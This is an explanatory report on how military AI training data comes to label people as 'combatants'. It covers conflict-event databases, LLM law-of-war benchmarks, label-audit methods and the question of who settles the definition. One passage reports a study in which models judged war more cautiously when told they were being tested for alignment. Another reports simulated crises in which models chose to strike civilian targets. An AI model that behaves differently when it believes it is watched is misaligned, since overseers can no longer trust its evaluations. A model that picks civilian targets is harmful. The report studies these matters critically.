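A model can pick up a definition of "combatant" without being trained on target lists or strike files. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in large collections of text, which include news reports about air strikes. Image-recognition systems learn from pictures that people have labeled. In both cases someone, perhaps a press officer, reporter, research assistant or annotator, has already decided who was a fighter.

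### From an army statement to a database entry

US officials and villagers disagreed about who died in a strike in Pakistan on 17 March 2011. A reporter who could reach only the officials would have written that militants died. A researcher later entering that report in a database of political violence would probably have recorded an attack on militants, because nothing in the report suggested otherwise. A language model could then learn the label from both the article and the database, which would agree only because both relied on the same officials.

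Event databases also have their own definitions. *LEMONADE* (2025), a multilingual dataset of conflict events, sets out the rule of the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), one of the most widely used databases. ACLED defines civilians as unarmed. If it is unclear who the victim was, coders record "violence against civilians" when the person was unarmed and could not defend themselves or counter-attack. The category also covers the killing of captured fighters, who are not civilians in law.

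ACLED's rule depends on whether the victim could fight back at that moment, while the legal tests depend on his role or his acts. Suppose a missile kills a man in bed and nobody knows what he did for a living. ACLED's coders would record violence against civilians, but under the default that American officials described in 2012 he would count as an enemy. A farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals is not a civilian in ACLED's sense, though the law protects him until he joins the fighting. ACLED's rule for unclear cases helps only if the source expresses doubt, so it doesn't help with a report that "three militants died in an air strike."

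Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how closely models reproduce ACLED's categories. They gave six models 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon and treated ACLED's label as the right answer. Four of the models were small and general-purpose, and the researchers had trained the other two further ("fine-tuned" them) on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The fine-tuned models matched ACLED's labels 94–97% of the time, and the general ones 62–79%.

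Some of the general models made mistakes mostly in one direction. Google's Gemma 3 4B classified 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake in 362 cases. Fine-tuning removed the imbalance by teaching the models ACLED's answers, so a fine-tuned model will also repeat any mistakes in ACLED's sources or definitions.

The study's headline finding about bias is less convincing. In Nigeria the fine-tuned models were about 31 percentage points less likely to label an event as violence against civilians when state forces were involved, but that could mean that rebels and bandits attack civilians more often in ACLED's records. A more informative test is to count how many of the events that ACLED coded as violence against civilians each model recognised. One fine-tuned model's recognition rate was four points lower when the attackers were soldiers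 or police, a gap that chance could explain. The rate for Mistral 7B, a general model, was 22.5 points lower.

The general models also changed their labels when the researchers changed a few words. Adding "unprovoked" or a similar marker to the Nigerian reports changed about a fifth of the labels, compared with 4% for neutral edits. For Cameroon, replacing the original verb with "engaged" changed half the labels, but there were only six cases. Some of these changes are reasonable, since an unprovoked attack is less likely to be a battle. But one of the warring parties often supplies the wording, and an army that says its troops "engaged" some men is describing the event as a fight between two sides.

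### Six reports about destroyed hideouts

The clearest evidence that written rules may not settle who counts as a combatant comes from *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), an audit of the codebook, or coding rules, for a dataset of political violence in Pakistan. Human coders had sorted short news reports into twelve categories, including government attacks on civilians and government attacks on non-state combatants. Tai and Li gave the rules to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and had it label 573 of the reports without further training.

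The model found only 46% of the reports that human coders had labelled as government attacks on civilians. It labelled another 24% as attacks on non-state combatants. Tai and Li read a sample of the disagreements and found that human coders had given opposite labels to very similar reports. They list six of these reports, none of which mentions a casualty or an exchange of fire.

| What the report describes | Human coders' label |
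|---|---|
| Police and an elite unit destroy four hideouts of a Pakistani Taliban commander | Attack on civilians |
| Security forces demolish several houses of suspected militants | Attack on civilians |
| District police demolish the hideouts of "outlaws" in a ten-hour operation | Attack on civilians |
| Helicopter gunships destroy at least three militant hideouts | Attack on combatants |
| Jets and helicopter gunships pound suspected militant hideouts | Attack on combatants |
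| Helicopter gunships bomb several hideouts without causing casualties | Attack on combatants |

The model labelled all six reports as attacks on combatants, including two that describe the militants only as "suspected".

The coders chose "civilians" whenever ground forces did the demolition and "combatants" whenever aircraft did, although Tai and Li treat these labels as inconsistent. A seventh report, in which troops with tanks and artillery destroyed eight houses during a search, also fits the pattern, with the label "attack on civilians". The coders may have reasoned that troops who can demolish a house already control it and are punishing the owner, whereas an air strike is part of a battle. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since assigning the first six labels at random would produce a split this clean about one time in ten.

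If the coders did follow such a convention, they did not get it from the law, since neither the Red Cross test nor the American one depends on whether the attacker came by helicopter. Results from Mistral 7B, another model in the audit, give some support to the idea of an unwritten rule. Other researchers had fine-tuned it on the human coders' labels, and it found 70% of the attacks on civilians, far more than Llama found from the written rules. It must have learned something from the examples that Llama did not get from the codebook, although the gain may have come partly from other kinds of report.

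Tai and Li's procedure sorts each pattern of disagreement by cause. The model may have misapplied a clear rule, the written rule may be defective, the human label may be doubtful, or the case may need a new rule that only subject experts can supply. They rewrite the codebook only when a rule is defective, as they did with the entries for "other" and assassination. The assassination entry had covered any body found with bullet wounds, and the new wording also requires the report to show that someone singled out the victim.

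Tai and Li then tested the new codebook on 1,045 fresh reports. The score for "other", which combines precision with the share of cases found, rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They left the entries on civilians and combatants unchanged because they did not want to reword a rule just to reproduce doubtful labels. That decision seems right, but the model found only 26% of the 78 government attacks on civilians, down from 33% under the old codebook. With the new codebook, it labelled only about 24 reports as attacks on civilians. The sample was not representative of the whole dataset, so these figures do not give a national undercount, but anyone who used the model to count such attacks would probably get far too few.

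Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, recommend that people review the texts on which language models disagree. They had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies, and the models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the students. Clearer rules increased agreement. This kind of review would work less well for the hideouts if every model takes the word "militant" at face value, as Llama did, because the models would then agree and no reviewer would see the reports.

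### Language models given targeting scenarios

Several recent benchmarks test whether language models know or follow the law of war. Most settle the status of the people involved before the model starts.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules. The best, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%, and the stronger models did well on questions about positive identification and hostile intent. The researchers required every correct answer to follow unambiguously from a passage of doctrine, and they removed questions on which reviewers disagreed. This makes the test fair but excludes the cases that lawyers argue about, so a model could get full marks without having to decide whether a cook counts as a combatant.

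Tests of refusal have a similar limit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 requests that openly broke the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. A request for help in killing civilians already identifies the targets as civilians. An officer who mistook the civilians in a convoy for insurgents would describe them as insurgents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would refuse that officer's request.

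In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three older models played the governments of rival states and chose actions from a list. All three chose to strike civilian targets, in 16.7% to 66.7% of their simulations. Drinkall had classified the possible targets, such as airbases, power plants and hospitals, in advance. He also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, calculated from three past attacks in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, another event database. If that database had classed some dead civilians as fighters, the benchmark would understate the harm.

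*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to this problem. It tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations that tested legal compliance, and Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough for a laptop, did so in 31%. The models also made worse tactical decisions in insurgencies than in wars between states. Claude's score, for example, fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

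Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the difficulty of telling who is a combatant. This is plausible, but they did not score that judgement separately, and insurgencies differ from wars between states in many other ways. Another weakness is that three of the nine language models under test did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers.

A scenario in *Poli-Bias* (2026) includes a person of uncertain status. An air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one "suspected militant", and 106 civilians die. The model's answer described the attack as a severe violation of the law, whichever of two countries carried it out. The scenario also states that the attacker could have used more precise weapons, so the strike would probably be unlawful whoever the suspect was. The answer therefore does not show how the model would treat him if he had been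 alone.

Models may also do well on such tests because they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Before he added it, the likelihood of success was the most important factor for 17 of the models. Afterwards, civilian casualties were the most important factor for 12. Models may likewise be more careful about civilians in a legal benchmark than in an analyst's daily work.

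Chupilkin varied five facts about the war in different combinations to measure how much each one mattered. A researcher could use the same method for the missing experiment, describing an unidentified man and varying whether he is armed, whom he is with, what he does for a living and whether the report calls him a "militant". The results would show which facts the model relies on, and the researcher could compare those facts with each legal test.

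This matters because armies already use these models. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, write that the United States used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and credited its AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day. They add that the developers' safety tests do not cover the law of war. However, they do not trace any strike in Iran to a label from the press or an event database, and the benchmarks tested commercial and open models, not military systems, so the connection between such labels and strikes is an inference. An army could also give a model its own definition of a target, or fine-tune it on its own records. Drinkall thinks it plausible that risky tendencies would survive such retraining, but he did not test that.

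### What an annotator can see

People who label images face a harder version of the coder's problem, because a picture doesn't include a description of who someone is. The table compares what an annotator can mark in drone footage with what a lawyer would still need to know.

| Visible in the footage | Still unknown |
|---|---|
| A uniform | Whether the wearer is a medic, or has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight |
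| A rifle | Whether its owner belongs to an armed group or is taking part in an attack |
| The shape of an adult man | His role and what he is doing |
| A man loading crates into a truck | What the crates contain, whom he works for and whether they are for a particular operation |
| Someone lying still | Whether the person is sleeping, hiding or wounded |

Annotators who mark only "person" and "rifle" do not have to apply a definition of a combatant. The definition enters later, when someone writes a rule that issues an alert for a person with a rifle. If annotators must choose between "combatant" and "civilian" instead, they have to guess at what they don't know. The analysts who watched the Uruzgan convoy guessed in much the same way when they took adult men, and one adolescent, for Taliban.

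General-purpose image models can also absorb associations that no annotator intended. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train such models. It found that the collection disproportionately linked men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content. It also found that simple counts of which words and people appeared together predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two well-known models. The study did not make the same calculation for ethnicity or connect the collection to any military system.

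Much less is known about the labels in military programmes. Drinkall's survey of Pentagon contracts describes the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, as a tool for combining sensor data and detecting threats. "Threat" is not a legal category either, and the description does not specify whether the annotators marked objects, people or enemies.

*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep, reports that Ukraine's Defence Minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in March 2026 that battlefield data was being used to train targeting models in Delta, the country's command system. Fedorov has also promoted a scheme in which drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and can exchange those points for equipment. It is unclear from his confirmation which categories the annotators use for people, or whether a hit that earns points also becomes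 a training label.

If it does, the video makes it harder to invent a kill than it was in Colombia, where soldiers planted the evidence. But a video confirms only that a drone hit someone, and the person's status may still be unclear. The scheme could also skew which footage is collected. A pilot who recognises a farmer and turns away earns no points, so the collection might contain few examples of people who looked like targets but were not.

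On Ukraine's front line, this may cause few mistakes, because most people there are soldiers in two regular armies. A model trained on footage from there could learn to label a man walking along a tree line with a rifle as an enemy soldier, and usually be right. In a place like Yemen, where nearly all men are armed, the same model would flag farmers and shepherds as enemy soldiers.

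## How the origin of labels can be checked

Engineers who train a model on old target lists or strike reports usually inherit the labels and little else. An auditor can still learn a lot about those labels in five steps: trace them to whoever assigned them, look for odd gaps in the file, check whether related numbers are consistent, compare the file with evidence from outside the army, and have reviewers relabel a sample under each rival definition. Checking paperwork alone can expose many factual mistakes and some fabrication, but only relabelling measures how much the dispute over "combatant" changes what a model does.

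### Tracing a label

An auditor needs six facts about each label.

| Field | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The role and unit of the person who assigned the label | Nobody can tell a commander's estimate from an analyst's finding |
| When | The dates of the label and of the evidence | A reader may assume a rule that came later |
| Evidence | The kinds of source, and how many were independent | Two entries based on one informer look like confirmation |
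| Definition | The rule in force, with its version | A supply driver and a gunman look the same |
| Finding or default | Whether someone established the person's status or a rule supplied it | Unidentified men become known enemies |
| Expiry date | When the label lapses unless somebody renews it | A man who left the group years ago stays on the list |

Some military forms record part of this. One entry in operation reports from Afghanistan released by the Australian Department of Defence (2024) separates a "confirmed" enemy death from a "possible" one suggested by radio traffic. That is better than a bare total, but the entry does not make clear whether "confirmed" means the unit was sure the man was dead or sure he was an enemy.

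Existing documentation standards for training data cover some of the information needed to check where labels came from. The best known is *Datasheets for Datasets*, a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018. It has dataset makers record who collected the data and over what period, whether they observed it directly or inferred it, how they cleaned and labelled it, any known errors, and whether they kept the raw version. The European Union's AI Act requires similar documentation for high-risk systems, including a description of labelling procedures, but exempts military systems. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI call for "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources but don't specify what to record.

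These standards describe a dataset as a whole. The makers of a target list could truthfully write that trained analysts had labelled known operatives without revealing which entries were firefighters. None of the standards specifically requires a record of whether each label was based on a finding or assigned by default.

In 2016, California's state auditor looked for the evidence behind 100 people's entries in CalGang, a police database of suspected gang members. The auditor concluded that 13 of the people did not belong in the database, and that the police could not support 131 of the 563 reasons they had given for the entries. The auditor also found 42 people who, according to the database, were less than a year old when the police entered them, 28 of them for admitting that they were gang members. Federal rules required the police to delete entries after five years unless they renewed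 them, but more than 600 entries had deletion dates beyond that limit, some over a century away.

That audit worked because the police had written criteria and still had many of their files. It tested whether people met the criteria, but not whether the criteria were a good way to recognise a gang member. Even that limited check isn't possible when the record of a label's origin is missing, as it is for the seven courier phones that somebody "provided" to the NSA's engineers.

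### Gaps in the file

A mistake in the Phoenix database from Vietnam misled the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher, who used the database in 2007 to test whether suspects with strong evidence against them were more likely to be "neutralised", meaning killed, captured or persuaded to defect. They relied on a column headed "confirmed", which meant that three different sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified the suspect. In their results, confirmed suspects were much less likely to be neutralised. If that were true, the guilty could be much safer than the innocent when a government hunts for rebels.

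Douglass traced the result to a file conversion. The original computer stored "confirmed" as a 0 or a 1. The field applied to dossiers on people at large, not to the reports that offices filed after a death, capture or defection. When somebody converted the data to a modern format, the zeros became "No" instead of blanks, so all 48,074 of those reports had "No" in the column.

A rough calculation shows how large a false effect this can create. Suppose that confirmation made no difference to anyone's fate, and that analysts had confirmed half of the suspects with dossiers. Only about 1,700 neutralised people had a dossier record, so the converted file would look like this:

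| "Confirmed" column | Neutralised | At large | Share neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 850 | 12,000 | 7% |
| No | 48,900 | 12,000 | 80% |

A model trained on this file to predict who would be neutralised would learn that weak evidence is a strong sign of guilt.

Douglass found the error by studying which cells were empty. Nearly half of the database was blank, and the codebooks did not document how its makers had handled missing values. An algorithm sorted the columns into 11 groups and the records into nine by their patterns of gaps. The other dossier columns, such as the suspect's address and photograph, were mostly blank in the reports on neutralised people, but "confirmed" was full. Douglass then trained a random forest to distinguish real records from scrambled ones, a method that shows which columns depend on each other. The forest also grouped "confirmed" with the dossier paperwork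 rather than with the facts of the killings and arrests.

An auditor can start by counting the blanks in each column by type of record, office and month. A sudden change usually means that a form, a rule or a piece of software changed. Columns with no blanks and no variation are also suspect. For example, the Haymaker files record all 219 people killed in airstrikes as enemies.

This check can reveal that a rule or a conversion filled in a column, but it can't recover the missing answers. Nobody can now tell from the database whether the evidence against a Phoenix suspect affected his chances.

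### More bodies than weapons

Soldiers who kill armed men at close range normally recover the dead men's weapons. In 2011, officers at the headquarters of Britain's special forces noticed that one unit often had not. A public inquiry, the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan, is now examining killings by the Special Air Service (SAS) in the country between 2010 and 2013. Its *Summary of N1466’s Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* reports the evidence of one witness, a senior officer who oversaw operations from London, and is not a finding by the inquiry.

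That February, N1466 became worried when a colleague read out the figures for a raid with nine enemy dead and three weapons. These raids were meant to detain people. He had also noticed reports in which soldiers sent a detainee back into a building to help search it, then shot him because, they wrote, he had reached for a weapon.

N1466 considered several innocent explanations. Troops firing at a building may hit more people than were shooting from it, and people in a dark room may shoot each other. A second man might also pick up a dead man's rifle, but N1466 thought the man had a tiny chance of surviving long enough to use it, and some reports described several people "almost queuing up to pick up weapons". Earlier units had done the same job in the same conditions without producing such figures. The ratio should have been falling, because insurgents had learned that if they surrendered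 they would usually go free after 96 hours.

In April he asked two officers to go through the unit's written reports. They finished in four days, using no photographs or witnesses. One counted ten troubling incidents and the other eleven. N1466 said that people tend to give soldiers the benefit of the doubt when they read one report at a time, and that seeing the cases together on one page changed his view.

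The table adds three other raids, from Reid (2025), in *Who Dares, Kills*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network.

| Raid | Dead | Weapons in the soldiers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed at headquarters, February 2011 | 9 | 3 |
| Musa Qala, 9 February 2011 | 8 | 4 |
| Nawa, 16 February 2011 | 4 | 4, one for each man |
| Nimruz, 7 August 2012 | 4 | 1 grenade |

The Nawa raid would pass the check, yet British officers called it the "latest massacre" in an email the same day. The soldiers had reported that one detainee took a grenade from behind a curtain and another took a rifle from behind a table. Former soldiers and a member of an Afghan partner unit have described British troops planting weapons beside bodies, as Colombian soldiers did. Planting one weapon beside each body makes the number of weapons equal the number of dead, so the check can't detect it.

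An auditor with the photographs could make a more thorough check by searching hundreds of raids for weapons that appear in more than one. One officer told the inquiry that the same rifle seemed to be in several photographs, each time beside a different dead man. He noticed because Afghan fighters often decorated their rifles, which made them easy to tell apart.

Even an honest count of weapons would not establish who was a combatant, because a farmer may own a rifle and a Taliban commander may be asleep without one. A low count is still a reason to investigate, and investigators may find that the problem was the rule used to assign the label. Prospect quotes an internal British document that records a concern about an unofficial policy "to kill wherever possible fighting aged males on target". Reid found the term "military-aged males" in the incident report on a 2012 raid that killed four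 boys, two of them aged 12 and 14. The international force's spokesman had called the dead "four Taliban enemies".

The headquarters did not refer its findings to the military police in 2011. N1466 went to the military police himself in January 2015, after learning that the killings had continued at least into 2013.

### Evidence from outside the army

An audit that uses only military records will miss mistakes that the military never noticed. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, checked the American-led coalition's account of its air war in Iraq by visiting the sites of nearly 150 strikes. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, survivors and officials, examined bomb fragments and satellite images, and looked for Islamic State positions nearby. For three areas they tried to find every strike, 103 in all, and gave the dates and coordinates to coalition analysts at an air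 base in Qatar.

About one in five of the coalition strikes the reporters identified had killed civilians. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, so the reporters' rate was about 31 times as high. With about 100 strikes, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 13% to 29%, and even 13% is about 20 times the coalition's rate. The areas were also not a random sample of Iraq, and relatives may hide a dead man's links to the Islamic State.

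Basim Razzo survived a coalition strike on two family homes near Mosul in September 2015 that killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the target as an Islamic State car-bomb facility. If an engineer had collected that video as a training example, it would have had a clear picture and a precise location, but a false label. The military acknowledged the mistake only after Razzo had pressed his case for more than a year.

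Khan later analysed the 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties that the New York Times had obtained. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, and mistaken identity was a factor in about 4% of those. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and in nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Part of the difference may come from which sites she could reach, since the two sets of strikes are not the same. But a difference like this would also be expected if reviewers watched the same video as the people who ordered the strike and interpreted it the same way.

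Missing records make such comparisons harder. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) cites a 2021 evaluation that concluded that Central Command's reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions, because its units had followed the reporting rules inconsistently. In Britain, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, a 2025 tribunal case revealed that a minister may reject an allegation before the government publishes it. An auditor who sees only the published cases therefore cannot tell which allegations the minister rejected.

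### Relabelling a sample

Suppose an agency's records label thousands of people "operative" and nobody knows which definition the analysts used. The auditor draws 400 of these files at random and mixes in files on people whom the agency had cleared. Reviewers see the evidence in each file but not the old label, the model's score or what later happened to the person, because knowing that the army killed a man would tempt them to conclude that he was a fighter. One team applies the Red Cross test and the other applies the American one. Either team can answer that a file does not contain enough evidence. The figures below are invented.

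| Reviewers' answer for the 400 "operatives" | Red Cross test | American test |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the definition | 180 | 260 |
| Does not meet it | 120 | 60 |
| Not enough evidence | 100 | 80 |

Between 45% and 70% of the old labels would be correct under the Red Cross test, and between 65% and 85% under the American test, depending on who the unidentified people were. The width of each range shows how much evidence is missing, while the difference between the two ranges reflects the dispute over definitions.

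The engineers then train one model on each set of new labels, using the same people, features and settings. Each model flags the same number of people, say 2,000, so that a difference in thresholds is not mistaken for an effect of the definition. If 1,300 names are on both lists, each model has flagged 700 people whom the other did not. Some names would differ anyway, because many training methods depend partly on chance, so the engineers should also train two models on identical labels. If each of those flags 100 people whom the other does not, the definition accounts for roughly 600 of the 700 differences. An officer can understand that number without knowing statistics, and can ask to see some of the files.

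A few hundred relabelled files may be too few to train a good model, in which case reviewers have to work through the whole list or engineers have to estimate the remaining labels. The reviewers also need rules clear enough for them to label files consistently, and the coders who sorted the Pakistani hideout reports were inconsistent even with a written codebook. Including some files twice will show how often a reviewer labels the same file differently.

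No army appears to have published a test like this, but medical researchers have. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The researchers trained new models on the same patients with different labels and looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores. Black patients made up 14% of that group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The cost records were accurate, so checking the bills would not have exposed the problem.

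### What an audit cannot recover

Some labels cannot be checked because the evidence no longer exists. When British military police investigated the deaths of the four boys, they learned that someone had overwritten the video of the raid and lost the backup, and that the weapons had been "recycled or sold for parts". Frank Ledwidge, a barrister and former military officer, told Reid that ground troops sometimes asked drone operators to turn their cameras away before an unlawful killing. In such cases the video may run without a gap and show an empty field for a few minutes.

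The dead cannot explain what they were doing, and their relatives may not know or may have reasons not to tell. Secret evidence is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because an auditor with a security clearance can read it. But the public has to trust the auditor without being able to inspect the work, and an agency may refuse to help. The Inspector General's staff have clearances, for example, but the Pentagon's policy office denied them access to the tool it used to track its own progress on civilian protection.

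An audit cannot settle a disputed definition. An honest audit of the cook's label produces two answers and records the facts behind each, but someone else has to choose between them.

### Cost, secrecy and the long screwdriver

Military officers can object that an audit takes analysts away from the war. If two reviewers applied each definition to the 400 files and spent half an hour per file on each definition, relabelling would take 800 hours, or a month for five people. That is little compared with the staff and money that go into a targeting system, and the simpler checks take much less time. The British desk review took two busy officers four days. American officers told the Inspector General that misidentifying targets also wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties.

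The objection about sources is stronger. A training set that listed the informers behind each label would be extremely dangerous if it leaked. The file can instead contain a code for the type of source and a reference number, while the agency that recruited the informer keeps the key. Even this may identify the informer in a village where only two people could have known something, so some entries would need vaguer codes. Secret evidence can still be partly disclosed. The British inquiry questioned N1466 in closed hearings for about two and a half days, then published a long summary with ciphers in place of names and units.

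Another worry is that people at a distant headquarters will adjust things they do not understand, which British officers call the "long screwdriver". N1466 softened his first written warning because of it. The worry justifies not convicting anyone on the basis of a spreadsheet, but it is a weak reason to leave the reports unexamined, particularly since one of the two officers who reviewed them had recently commanded the same kind of raid. The soldiers also have less at stake in an audit of training labels than in a criminal inquiry, because an engineer can leave a doubtful case out of the training data without deciding that anybody lied.

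### The American offices since 2025

The United States had begun to build offices that could have done much of this work. In 2022, after press reports about botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan that put specialists in civilian harm into its regional commands, according to Just Security. By October 2024 it had filled nearly all of 166 posts (CIVIC, 2024). ProPublica reports a total staff of around 200, whose job included assessing reports of harm after an operation. These assessments are one of the few times when somebody might change an "enemy killed" entry to "civilian".

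The Army was also developing a shared platform, with standard incident reports, to hold these records. It had completed three of five planned test releases and expected to open the platform on 1 October 2025. The Inspector General found that the Army stopped paying for it before then, so the Pentagon never received it. The committee in charge of the whole programme had not met since December 2024, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs. All this happened without a formal decision. In February 2025, officials had proposed eliminating or shrinking the programme, but by April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision.

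Megan Rose told NPR (2026) that Central Command, which runs the war in Iran, lost all of its civilian-harm staff. She said Hegseth polled senior commanders on three options: cut the staff by 65%, keep one small office near the Pentagon, or close the programme. They rejected all three. Turse reports that the central office in Arlington, Virginia, went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials told him that the nine may not investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. If the office's new AI assistant draws on old assessments, few people are left to notice when it repeats the mistakes in them.

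On the day the Inspector General's findings came out in May 2026, the top American commander in the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

The Pentagon says it is obeying the law because it has appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the central office still has full-time staff. The Inspector General disagrees because the statute also calls for uniform standards for recording the data. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by late August the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the program. The Pentagon had told the Inspector General that it expected to finish reviewing its civilian-harm policy by the end of 2026.

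## Who should settle the definition before training

Every person in a training set needs a label, so somebody always settles the definition before training. If nobody with authority has ruled on whether a rebel group's police officers are combatants, the engineer who assembles the examples makes the choice, perhaps without noticing. Military lawyers, commanders, ministers, legislators, judges or an outside body such as the Red Cross could make it, but none of them has both the authority to choose and a clear view of how the choice affects a model.

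### The people who build the system

Engineers and intelligence analysts know the data best. They can find out that a list of "operatives" contains several hundred police officers, or that two offices used the word differently. They also choose the proxies for combatant status. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) warns that programmers' own assumptions can enter here, especially when the enemy wears no uniform. Prepaid phone cards and groups of armed men might look like signs of a fighter, but in some communities many civilians use prepaid phones, and men carry guns to hunt or celebrate.

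Engineers have no authority to interpret the law for a state, but they have reportedly made this choice before, when a data science team put rescue workers among Lavender's examples of operatives. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that the law does not oblige companies to design products that armies can use lawfully. Most British AI firms are small, and many have no lawyer of their own. The British Ministry of Defence nevertheless tells developers, in its guidance, to get their own legal advice about the framework that applies to their product. Sari and Evans reply that only the ministry can decide what Britain's obligations require. They also note that Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon's Maven system, promises that its products will be "informed" by its customers' obligations, which may be less than a promise to comply.

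Engineers can still list the hard cases, which nobody else can do. A minister who asks whether "members of the group" are combatants will get a general answer from a lawyer, but if an engineer reports that the list has 450 police officers, 300 drivers and 80 cooks, someone has to decide whether each category counts as combatants.

### Military lawyers and the review of new weapons

Military lawyers know the competing tests and can explain how a driver or a cook would be classified under each. They also have a legal review procedure that comes before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. SIPRI proposes that reviewers examine a system's datasets during this review. A reviewer could also ask which definition the labels follow.

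Article 36 probably does not cover most scoring software. Sari and Evans discuss a fictional case from the British defence laboratory Dstl, in which a commander orders a strike recommended by a system that relied on flawed data about civilians. They conclude that such a system is neither a weapon nor a means of attack, because it only informs a person's decision. It would become a method of attack if other forces struck the targets it nominated without any decision in between. By that reasoning, Lavender would fall outside the rule if the Israeli army describes it correctly, and arguably inside it if officers treated its output as an order. In any case, neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, so it does not bind them.

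The review also covers only whether a state could lawfully use the system, so Article 36 does not stop a government from building or keeping one that it could never lawfully deploy. The review can also come too late. Britain holds its first review when the ministry commits money to a project, but a company may have finished its product with private money by then. If the lawyers object, the ministry must pay for a redesign, restrict the system or abandon it, and Sari and Evans expect calls for a looser reading of the law to grow with the cost. A redesign may be impossible when the problem is in the labels, because files that contain only the word "operative" don't show which of the dead were police officers.

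The British lawyers who carry out these reviews already advise some military teams before a formal review begins, but they have no mandate to advise new companies. Sari and Evans want the ministry to give the lawyers that mandate and enough staff to carry it out, which seems a cheap improvement. But the lawyers can only advise, and the people they advise can ignore or replace them.

### Commanders

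Commanders have the clearest legal duty. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and cannot hand that duty to a machine. Commanders may also know things that no database contains, such as whether the police in a particular town man the front line at night.

According to Sari and Evans, a commander can rely on a system's output only if there is good reason to think that the system meets the legal standard. Otherwise the staff must review the evidence themselves, which limits them to human speed and raises the question of why they need the software. Sari and Evans write that attacking without either assurance is "no better than flipping a coin".

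It makes sense for commanders to set the threshold of certainty. A headquarters that can choose when to attack is legally expected to be more certain than a patrol under ambush, and nobody has agreed whether a "high" level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. But the definition of a combatant should not vary with circumstances in this way, because a police officer does not become a member of an armed group when a patrol comes under fire.

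Commanders also need targets, which can influence how they define a combatant, as the testimony of B., the officer who used Lavender, illustrates. Even a scrupulous commander usually gets involved after the engineers have finished, when it is possible to reject a score of 85 but too late to change what the score measures.

### Ministers and legislators

Governments have the strongest claim to settle the definition, because a state must decide how it interprets its own obligations. The Pentagon, for example, changed its manual in 2023 to presume that people are civilians. Legislatures can also define fighters by statute, but usually for purposes other than targeting. An Israeli law allows the army's chief of staff to detain an "unlawful combatant", defined as someone who took part in hostilities "whether directly or indirectly", or who belongs to a hostile force. Since 2006 Israel's Supreme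 Court has held that the army may not attack someone who takes part only indirectly. An engineer who labelled people detained under this law as combatants would train a model to identify people whom the army may detain but not attack.

The United States government recently chose its own definition. On 2 September 2025 the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs. Until then the Coast Guard had stopped such boats and detained their crews, because traffickers are civilians. About a month after the strike, the administration told Congress, in a confidential notice obtained by The Intercept (2025), that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. The notice called three men killed on another boat "unlawful combatants". Just Security explains that, on this theory, American forces may kill cartel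 members because of their membership, whatever they are doing at the time.

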